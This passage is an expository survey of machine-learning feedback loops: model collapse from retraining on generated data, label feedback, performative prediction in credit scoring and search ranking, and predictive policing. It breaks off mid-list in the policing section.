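The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low on average. With n samples, its expected value is 1 − 1/n times the true variance. Each round multiplies the expected variance by this factor again, so with n = 100 it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of the original, after 100 rounds. This is the one-number map with s = 0 and b = 0.99, and its fixed point is a variance of zero.

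The variance of a typical run falls further than this average, to about 13 per cent. A few runs with unusually wide curves pull the average up. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 100 per cent, but the variance of a typical run still shrinks to about 36 per cent, because random rises and falls multiply. For example, a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the starting value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with the corrected estimate the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

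Model collapse is slow when each round of training uses many samples. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), the standard deviation reaches zero after roughly n rounds, where n is the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds reduce the expected variance by only 0.01 per cent.

The mean has b = 1, so it drifts. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not from lost variety. The growth also depends on the n − 1 correction. With the plain maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance shrinks fast enough that the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds the original variance.

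### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a word occurs once in a large corpus, and a model that learns the word frequencies exactly generates a new corpus of the same length. The word occurs once on average in the new corpus, but there is about a 37 per cent chance that it doesn't occur at all. If it doesn't, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. Common words also become more or less frequent by chance, but they are very unlikely to disappear in one step.

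| Occurrences in the original corpus | Chance the word is gone after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.000003% |

Suresh and colleagues found that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to its original count. If the loop runs long enough, only one word remains in the corpus. Shumailov and colleagues note that each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency.

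Unlike a model that only counts words, a neural network can give some probability to a phrase absent from its training data, which slows this kind of loss but also lets the network generate phrases that no person would write.

### Language models retrained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2:

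1. They trained the model further on the real articles.
2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64.
3. They trained the next model on these continuations, which added up to a dataset of the original size.
4. They repeated this for several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

The measure was perplexity on real articles, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on none of the original data, the paper gives the decline in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the starting value of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the perplexity curves in an earlier version of the paper as rising, then partly recovering to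 between 12.5 and 50 per cent above the first model's perplexity. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, the decline in performance was minor.

The text became much stranger than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations mostly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced.

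Beam search was probably a cause too, along with sampling noise. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so rare phrasings had little chance of getting into the next training set. A penalty on repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

### Keeping the old data

In these loops, each model's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested adding the output to the old data instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Each new model started from random weights. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round for every model when the output replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

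An accumulating dataset also gets larger, which could explain the difference on its own. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore replaced all the data each round but made the synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Linear regression illustrates the difference between replacing data and accumulating it. Each round fits a line to noisy outputs of the previous line. If data are replaced, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so after n rounds the error is n times that of the first fit. If data accumulate, round i contributes 1/i of the pool, so its noise moves the fit 1/i as much as it would under replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first fit.

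| Squared error relative to the first fit | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, constant size | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replace, growing size | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

When data accumulate, the feedback strength is still 1 because each model's output repeats what the model already learned. Old errors therefore remain, but new errors shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

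Other models followed this pattern less closely. The error of a molecular shape generator stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation. The error of a face generator still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different design and a much smaller dataset, in which images deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

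### Avoided, or only delayed?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacing all data is unrealistic because developers' training sets keep growing. Meta's first Llama model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. About a quarter of web pages contained machine-written text in 2026, so a new crawl is also far from fully synthetic.

Keeping all the data is also an idealisation. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, note that training on an ever larger dataset soon becomes too expensive, so a practical compromise is to draw a fixed number of examples from the pool. After 99 synthetic batches, each the size of the original dataset, only 1 per cent of the sample would come from the original data. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human data after the first round of their experiments, while real developers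 do get some.

Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. In a 2023 experiment, the error of a face generator trained on accumulating data doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the increase had stopped.

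The regression example supports both readings. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the error is 1.63 times that of the first fit, which is not catastrophic. But 100 batches of real data would have reduced the error to a hundredth of the first fit's, so the error from the synthetic pool is about 160 times that from a real pool of the same size. A developer who added data this way to improve a model would get a slightly worse one.

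Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic: they think even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. That is plausible if collapse means that a model does worse than one trained only on real data. But collapse in this sense doesn't imply that errors keep growing, and they may not if each round adds new real data.

### A steady supply of real text

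Hardt worked out how fast real text corrects a language model's errors. Suppose a share r of each new training set is real text and the current model writes the rest. For any opening words, a new model that fits this mixture exactly predicts a blend of the true next-word probabilities and the current model's. This is the one-number map with a feedback strength of 1 − r. With 10 per cent real text, the error is multiplied by 0.9 each round, so about 35 per cent of the initial error remains after ten rounds.

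The error still goes to zero if the share of real data falls over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original value. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the error approaches half its original value.

Correction is much slower when developers keep all the data, because each new batch, along with the real text in it, makes up a smaller share of the pool than the one before. Hardt shows that if every batch contains the same share r of real text, the error falls in proportion to t⁻ʳ. The table assumes 10 per cent real text and an initial pool the same size as each later batch.

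| Initial error that remains | Only the newest model's text, plus 10% real | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 rounds | 35% | 81% |
| After 100 rounds | 0.003% | 66% |
| After 1,000 rounds | practically 0 | 52% |

This result is compatible with the finding that keeping old data is safer, because the two concern different errors. In the experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the first dataset was good and the danger came from noise added later, which a large pool of data dilutes. Hardt starts with a model that is already wrong, so a large pool preserves its mistakes.

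### What limited samples add

Hardt assumes unlimited samples, so each model matches its training mixture exactly. With n infinite, the factor 1 − 1/n in the Gaussian example would equal 1, so the variance would never shrink and the mean would never move. No rare word would be lost either. The analysis describes how an existing error fades but leaves out the sampling noise that keeps creating new errors.

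Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, account for the new errors that each round of training adds in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If a share r of each training set is fresh, an error made m rounds ago counts for (1 − r)²ᵐ of its original size, measured as a squared distance. If every round adds an equally large error, the total settles at about 5.3 times the error of one round with 10 per cent fresh data, and at about 1.3 times with 50 per cent. The formula holds only up to constant factors and a bias term, and only when the error in each round is small.

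Errors can still disappear if the data accumulate, since the noise then shrinks as the pool grows. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, gave an exact criterion for a Gaussian. For each round, multiply the real share of the new batch by that batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted mean and variance converge to the true values if these products add up to infinity, and otherwise they do not. Hardt's condition for pooled text has the same sum, so in this case limited samples don't change whether the loop recovers. The criterion rests on several assumptions:

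- The real data follow one Gaussian distribution that never changes, and the model is also a Gaussian.
- The first batch is entirely real.
- The program keeps every sample and gives real and generated ones the same weight, since it can't tell them apart.
- Earlier data affect a new batch only through the current fit.

With batches of constant size, any fixed positive share of real data is enough. A share that falls like 1/log t is also enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not. With no new real data, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value, however long the loop runs.

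Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of samples, as it would with real data. If more than half is generated, the squared error falls only as N⁻²ʳ, where r is the real share of each batch, because early errors fade more slowly than new noise averages out. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as many samples at a real share of 10 per cent, and about 10¹⁵ times as many at 1 per cent. In the simulations with a 10 per cent real share, the error rose by a quarter before it began to fall.

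These rates suggest when detecting generated data is worthwhile. If 90 to 95 per cent of a million samples are generated, discarding those would improve the estimate as much as having about a thousand times as much real data. When generated samples are a minority, the gain stays modest however much data there is.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on small photographs. When every batch included some real data, image quality stayed better than at the start, though it improved more slowly with a smaller share of real data. When that share was low, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. The simple model and training method may be the cause, as they suggest, but neural networks don't satisfy the theory's first assumption anyway.

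### Labels that return as training data

The models described so far generate whole texts or images. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a loop in which the inputs are always real but a model supplies many of the labels. For example, some people tag their photographs by hand and others let a model do it. All the tagged photographs end up online, and the model's developer later trains a new model on them.

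Suppose a set of photographs shows women in hospital clothing, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish them. The most accurate classifier would label every one "nurse". If people correctly label 20 per cent of each new batch and this classifier labels the rest, 93 per cent of the new labels will be "nurse". As the dataset grows, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 per cent towards 93.

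A model that draws labels at random in the right proportions would label two thirds of the photographs "nurse". Its accuracy would be 56 per cent instead of 67, but the dataset would keep its original balance. Choosing the most likely label therefore makes individual predictions more accurate but produces worse data for training a successor.

Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a bound. Suppose a model's labels are never more biased than its training data by more than δ. If each round adds m human labels and k model labels, the total bias never exceeds

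δ (m + k)/m

This bound is the fixed point of the one-number map with a constant push δ and a feedback strength of k/(m + k), the model's share of the new labels. The bias can reach 5δ if models supply 80 per cent of new labels, and 2δ if they supply half. The bound assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset and that people keep taking the same kinds of photographs.

They tested it on three tasks and retrained the model on the whole growing dataset in each round.

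One experiment used small photographs, half of them of dogs. After 90 rounds, the classifier's share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80 per cent of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half, even though always choosing the likeliest label might have made it overpredict dogs more and more. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. A network that fits its training labels perfectly also memorises the unusual ones, so among images it finds hard to tell apart, its answers occur in about the same proportions as the training labels. It therefore acts like a sampler, although it makes no random choices. Researchers have observed this pattern but have not proved it in general.

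**People in everyday scenes.** For activities such as cooking, in which about 70 per cent of the people were labelled as women, the first model already predicted "woman" 90 per cent of the time. With δ at 20 points, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it sets no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when 80 per cent of the labels came from the model, and 95 per cent when half did. The bias also grew in the other direction. For activities in which 20 to 40 per cent of the people were women, the model ended up predicting "woman" less than 10 per cent of the time.

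GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences from the web, and 80 per cent of each new batch of training data came from the model. One version drew words at random from the most probable ones, and the other used beam search. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with random draws and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5 per cent with random draws and fell to 11.5 per cent with beam search. The fall also amplified a bias, because the first model already produced a smaller share of toxic completions than the 23 per cent in the original text.

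Taori and Hashimoto induced the memorising effect deliberately by training GPT-2 for five times as long, until it overfitted. Beam search then ended with 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7, but perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of the five-word sequences the model wrote came straight from its training data.

Many language models generate text with a sampling temperature, which controls how strongly they favour likelier words. A temperature T multiplies the log-odds between two words by 1/T. Given two words with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, a model sampling at T = 0.3 picks the likelier one 79 per cent of the time. If the next model learns these new proportions exactly and samples at the same temperature, it picks that word 99 per cent of the time. The feedback strength on the log-odds is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so this loop runs away even with unlimited samples.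 Consistent with this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when each model's output replaced the previous training data, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces, and which outputs they choose affects how the loop behaves. Shi and colleagues trained diffusion models on photographs, starting with 32,768 real ones and replacing the whole set with generated images each round. The early models produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training images. The generated images had gathered in tight clusters, which left less to learn and made the set easy to memorise. How closely the images were packed together predicted this copying much better than the variance of the data, which the Gaussian theory tracks.

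They therefore chose training images from a larger pool to keep the set spread out. This slowed the shift towards copying and produced better and more varied images than loops without the selection. But the selection corrects only one known failure, and it may pick images that are far from all the others because they are badly drawn.

Selection can also speed up the loss of variety, as Zhang and Chen (2026) note in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, citing a result on biased selection. Suppose an unusual style makes up 10 per cent of a model's output, and raters accept it half as often as the common style. If each new model reproduces the accepted mixture, the ratio of the unusual style to the common one halves every round, and after five rounds the unusual style makes up about 0.35 per cent of the output.

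Zhang and Chen studied programs that choose variables instead of examples. With thousands of gene measurements and few patients, analysts often keep only the genes most strongly related to the outcome and fit a model to those. In a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 genes, labels from successive models changed which genes were kept. Predictions got worse even when the final model trained on the real labels, because it could no longer use the discarded genes. Collecting more synthetic labels doesn't help if ranking genes by those labels puts the wrong ones first.

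Another option is to filter out all machine-written data. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers put a hidden statistical watermark in the output of their translation system so they could avoid training on it later. Xie and Hu list watermarks among the current countermeasures, but a developer can use them only to filter out output that has been watermarked.

Checking outputs for correctness adds outside information if the check doesn't depend on the model. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's solutions are right, and a checker passes 90 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the solutions that pass, 93 per cent are right. If the next model, trained on those solutions, is also right 93 per cent of the time, filtering its output with the same checker raises the share to 99 per cent.

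The result changes if the checker can't detect one kind of mistake. Suppose 5 per cent of the original solutions, out of the 40 per cent that are wrong, contain this mistake and pass as often as correct solutions. Solutions with other mistakes nearly disappear within a few rounds, but these grow from 5 to 7.7 per cent of the output and stay there.

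## Credit scores that change the borrowers they predict

A lender's predictions can affect whether borrowers default by changing the interest they are charged. Applicants who find out what the score rewards may also adjust their records, for example by closing credit lines. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such effects. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise", which perform an act by being said.

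The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a widely believed economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose a published forecast of a party's vote share changes how people vote. If the forecast is 0 per cent, the result cannot be lower, and if it is 100 per cent, the result cannot be higher. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must therefore match the result it produces, though the argument gives no method for finding it.

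### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, such as the weights a bank gives to income and debt. The distribution map D takes θ to the distribution of applicants and outcomes that results when the bank uses that model. Different models can lead to different data because applicants change their records, default rates change, or the bank sees repayments only from people it accepts. A given model always produces the same distribution, whatever models the bank used before.

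A performatively stable model is a fixed point of repeated retraining, so no other model has a lower loss on the data the stable model causes. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it causes.

The two can differ, as a small example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose a bank has two equally common kinds of borrower, and would see default rates of 70 and 30 per cent if its predictions had no effect. It predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the riskier kind and 0.5 − θ for the safer kind. Because predictions affect interest rates, the actual rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. Retraining with squared error then gives

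θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.2 θ(now)

This is the one-number map with s = 0.2 and b = 0.2, and it settles at 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted default, riskier kind | Actual default, riskier kind | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts both default rates correctly. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of borrower, which pushes their default rates further apart and makes outcomes closer to certain, and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing loss by fitting the existing data "learning" and reducing it by changing the data "steering". Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error by 0.007 on the existing data, but the resulting change in the data lowers it by 0.011. "Optimal"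 refers only to the bank's prediction error. The riskier borrowers default more often under the optimal model, so a bank that cared about repayment would need a different loss.

A bank can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. This test cannot establish that the model is optimal, because current data don't show how applicants would respond to a model the bank has never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

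### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem uses three constants:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data they cause are at most ε apart. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that records would have to move to turn one set into the other.
- **Curvature, γ.** The slope of the loss changes by at least γ when θ moves by one unit, so the loss is bowl-shaped and never flat.
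- **Smoothness, β.** The slope changes by at most β when a record moves by one unit. A larger β means a less smooth loss. The original theorem puts the same limit on changes in θ, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter proof that doesn't need this.

By the theorem, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting model. With ε = 0.1, β = 4 and γ = 1, for example, the factor is 0.4, so at most about 1 per cent of the initial distance remains after five rounds.

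The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart. Deploying them produces data sets that differ by at most εd. Retraining on the first data set finds the model with the lowest average loss, where the average slope of the loss is zero. On the second data set, the slope at that model is at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the model with the lowest average loss on the second data set is at most βεd/γ away.

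For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. This limit cannot be loosened in general, because if the outcome is always 1 + εθ and the model predicts θ, retraining follows the one-number map with b = ε, which does not converge once ε reaches 1.

If the loss has no curvature, even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ for some small positive ε, and the loss is yθ, which is linear in θ for a fixed y. If the current θ is positive, so is y, and θ = −1 minimizes the loss. That makes y negative, so the next round chooses θ = 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. A loss with a sharp corner can cause similar jumps.

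A sudden change in behaviour can rule out a stable model. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when its predicted chance of congestion is at least one half, and use it otherwise. A forecast of 1 leaves the road empty and a forecast of 0 jams it, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's argument fails here because the outcome does not change smoothly with the forecast.

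When the theorem's condition holds, the stable model is also within 2Lε/γ of every optimal model, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. In the two-borrower example, retraining missed the optimum, but the resulting model was only slightly less accurate than the optimal one.

These results assume that the bank sees the whole distribution each round. With finite samples, the number of records required for Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee grows exponentially with the number of variables. For ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the requirement by about 2,000. That is probably too pessimistic, because a later result in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey covers a method that uses only one new record per update. The method takes smaller and smaller steps, and its expected squared distance to the stable model falls roughly in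 inverse proportion to the number of updates.

### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had.

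The bank predicted default with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability. Applicants wanted a lower predicted risk, but larger changes to their records cost them disproportionately more. Their best response was to move each changeable feature by

x(new) = x − εθ

where θ is that feature's weight. A larger ε means that changes are cheaper. Nobody's chance of default changed, so the applicants were only gaming the score.

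Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. The theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.02, because a penalty on large weights gave the bank's loss a curvature of about 0.054 and the paper's formula for β gives about 2.5. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was below this limit.

In a version with two features, both changeable, a large ε made the weights oscillate, probably because large weights make all applicants move far in the same direction, so the same weights then underestimate the average risk. The next fit has smaller weights, applicants barely move, and large weights fit well again.

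This failure occurs because the paper's loss has no separate constant, so the weights have to correct for the shift. Every applicant moves by the same amount, so a bank could otherwise cancel the shift by adding a constant to everyone's total and leaving the weights alone. Real applicants would also differ in how far they could move, and few would know the weights.

### Borrowers who respond slowly

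Drivers may respond to a new traffic forecast within hours, but borrowers can take years to learn what a lender rewards. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the next data depend on the current data as well as on the model. They proved that retraining settles if

ε (1 + β/γ) < 1

where ε now limits the effect of both. For squared error this requires ε to be below 0.5, half the earlier limit.

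In their example, the next outcome is 1 plus ε times the current outcome plus ε times the prediction. The retrained model predicts that the current outcome will repeat, so the two terms add and the feedback strength is 2ε. At ε = 0.6, the strength is 1.2, which is above 1, so the predictions diverge. Without the current-outcome term, they would settle at 2.5.

Waiting longer between retrainings would not help. If the bank kept a prediction f fixed, the outcome would gradually approach (1 + 0.6f)/0.4, which rises by 1.5 for each unit of f. Memory makes the condition stricter here by amplifying the response, not by delaying it.

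A delay alone does not change the original limit of γ/β. Brown and colleagues proved this for a population of several groups, where one group responds to the current model, another to the previous model, and so on. Delay can also steady a loop that overshoots. If only half the population responds each round, the effect is the same as moving a copy of the predictor halfway at each refresh.

Brown and colleagues also reran the credit simulation with three such groups, each a copy of the original dataset. Retraining converged to a stable model at both ε = 1 and ε = 25. If the penalty on large weights was the same as before, 25 is about a thousand times the limit below which convergence is guaranteed. Retraining every round reached the stable model sooner, but waiting three rounds for all the groups to catch up took fewer retrainings at these two strengths.

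At ε = 25, the group that responded first received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the group that responded last. Waiting reduced the gap only slightly, to 2.09 per cent.

A real lender can see at once how applicants' records have changed, but it may also have to wait years to learn whether those applicants default, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. Until then, it cannot tell gaming from a real improvement in an applicant's finances.

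### Feedback stronger than the limit

The convergence theorem offers no help when a model strongly influences its own data. Hardt asks what retraining can still recover in that case. He assumes that every case x follows the one-number map, with its own outside signal s(x) but the same feedback strength b. (This is called an affine response.) If the loss is squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, retraining gives

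f(next) = (s + b f(now)) / (1 + δ)

The loop settles when the size of b is below 1 + δ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version of the theorem also implies this, because the penalty adds curvature. Hardt's main addition is the point where the loop settles, s/(1 + δ − b). With positive feedback below the limit, every case's signal is multiplied by the same positive number, so the predictions end up in the right order and proportions.

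Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes people will watch each of two videos, A and B. Quality contributes 1 minute for A and 2 minutes for B, the feedback strength is 2, and the penalty is 3. The platform starts out badly wrong about which video is better.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for A | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Prediction for B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |

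By round 4 the order is right. Without the penalty, A's prediction would have grown from 4.5 to 10, 21 and 43.

Two retrainings are enough to calculate the feedback strength. A's prediction changed by −2 in the first round and −1 in the second. Each round multiplies the change by b/(1 + δ), so b/4 = 0.5 and b = 2. The signal is then 4 × 2.5 − 2 × 4.5 = 1 for A and 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0 = 2 for B. This works even if the loop would diverge. In practice, it would be better for the platform not to wait for the loop to settle, because the changes shrink as it does and sampling noise can soon exceed them.

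When only the order of predictions matters, the platform can rescale the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. If the signal has strength a and the positive feedback has strength b, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal falls each round to at most b/(a + b) of its previous value. In Hardt's example, clicks are 90 per cent due to display and 10 per cent due to quality. Predictions that start at a right angle to the signal are then at most 38 degrees from it after ten rounds, 14 degrees after twenty and less than 1 degree after fifty. The method fails only if the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal.

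### What the penalty does not recover

The predictions settle too low, at 0.5 and 1 minutes in the example, while people watch for 2 and 4. The platform could multiply the predictions by four for its own budget, since a private forecast doesn't affect viewers. But if it used the corrected numbers to decide how prominently to show the videos, watch times would rise to 5 and 10 minutes, and the forecasts would be wrong again.

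The two-step calculation also gives the stable point of the original loss, s/(1 − b), but that point can be useless. Here it is −1 minute for A and −2 minutes for B. These values are impossible, and they put the videos in the wrong order.

Feedback that differs between videos can also distort the ranking. Suppose A benefits more from prominent display, with a feedback strength of 2.5 compared with 0.5 for B. At a penalty of δ = 3, A settles at 0.67 and B at 0.57, so A ranks higher even though it is the worse video. Raising the penalty to 9 would restore the right order, with A at 0.13 and B at 0.21, but would move both predictions even further from actual watch times. The platform could instead apply the two-step calculation to each video separately, but it would need enough data on each one. If the signal or the feedback also changes over time, the calculation needs further assumptions.

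Hardt extends the affine map to default probabilities. The map holds without a penalty if the log-odds of default equal s plus b times the predicted log-odds and the bank trains with logistic loss. This would not describe a bank that rejects everyone above a fixed risk score, because a tiny change in a prediction could decide whether someone gets a loan.

### Measuring the effect on real people

Search engines offer good evidence that predictions change behaviour, because they rank results by predicted usefulness and people tend to click what they see first. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this with a browser extension that 85 volunteers installed. Before volunteers saw each results page, the extension randomly left it unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid adverts and shopping boxes. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks,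 nearly all on Google.

Moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, and moving it down two places reduced the share by 27 percentage points. On searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with adverts and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent. The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the volunteers may not be typical, but the European Commission had reported during its case against Google that a two-place drop had a similar effect in Britain.

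Position also affects how often people click on adverts. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an observational study in which the first advertising slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, an increase of about 21 per cent.

In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. They conclude that all these rankings are close to stable, so a search engine that sorted results by clicks could keep whichever order it started with. But Google's usual top result received more clicks in first place than the others did when moved there, so the clicks still contained some information about relevance. Randomly swapping results is one way to separate that information from the effect of position.

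The experiment did not retrain anything, so calculating the strength of the feedback would also require knowing how much a search engine's next ranking changes in response to extra clicks, which the extension did not control. The analysis also assumes that rearranging a page does not affect how the same person behaves in later searches. The researchers kept the changes small to make this plausible, but over many rounds of retraining people might lose trust in a search engine or learn to look further down the page.

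Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Such a study would cover only the responses to the models deployed, and each response could take years to develop. It might also be unethical, since a bank would have to lend according to models it expected to be worse to see how borrowers responded. Most experiments therefore add an invented response to real records, as the credit simulation did.

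## Crime forecasts that decide where police look

A crime forecast can distort its own training data because police find some crimes only where they patrol. Suppose drug use is equally common in two districts, but a forecast sends most patrols to one of them. Officers then make most of their drug arrests there, and the next forecast, trained on those arrests, ranks that district even higher. This can happen even if the forecast has no effect on drug use, whereas a lender's score can change whether a borrower defaults. One popular forecasting method comes from earthquake research, which doesn't have this problem because, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains, seismographs are everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen.

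Police records include incidents that officers discover on patrol and incidents that residents report. Only the discovered incidents depend directly on where the forecast sent the patrols.

### Drug records in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examines how far police records differ from actual crime by comparing drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. The estimate combined a simulated population of the city with a 2011 national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

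Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of forecasting software. It predicts the next day's crime rate in each square of a grid:

rate = μ + sum of θω e^(−ω × age) over the square's past recorded crimes

Here μ is the square's background rate, and age is the time since each crime. A newly recorded crime raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Police give extra attention to the squares with the highest predicted rates.

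For 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The forecasts only reproduced the imbalance in the records, so this result involves no feedback. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded in every targeted square and included the extra crimes in later training data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other squares then grew wider than in the original run.

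The 20 per cent increase was an assumption, and it limits the loop because a square targeted every day would end up with only 20 per cent more recorded crime, however long the simulation ran.

PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime or train on arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that the feedback result did not depend on the estimate of drug use. This defends the mechanism well, but the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the record comes from patrols. Drug possession is probably close to the worst case, because it rarely has a victim who calls the police.

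### Two districts and one officer

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. It has one officer, two districts and three assumptions:

- Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to the number of incidents on record there.
- The chance of discovering an incident equals the district's true crime rate.
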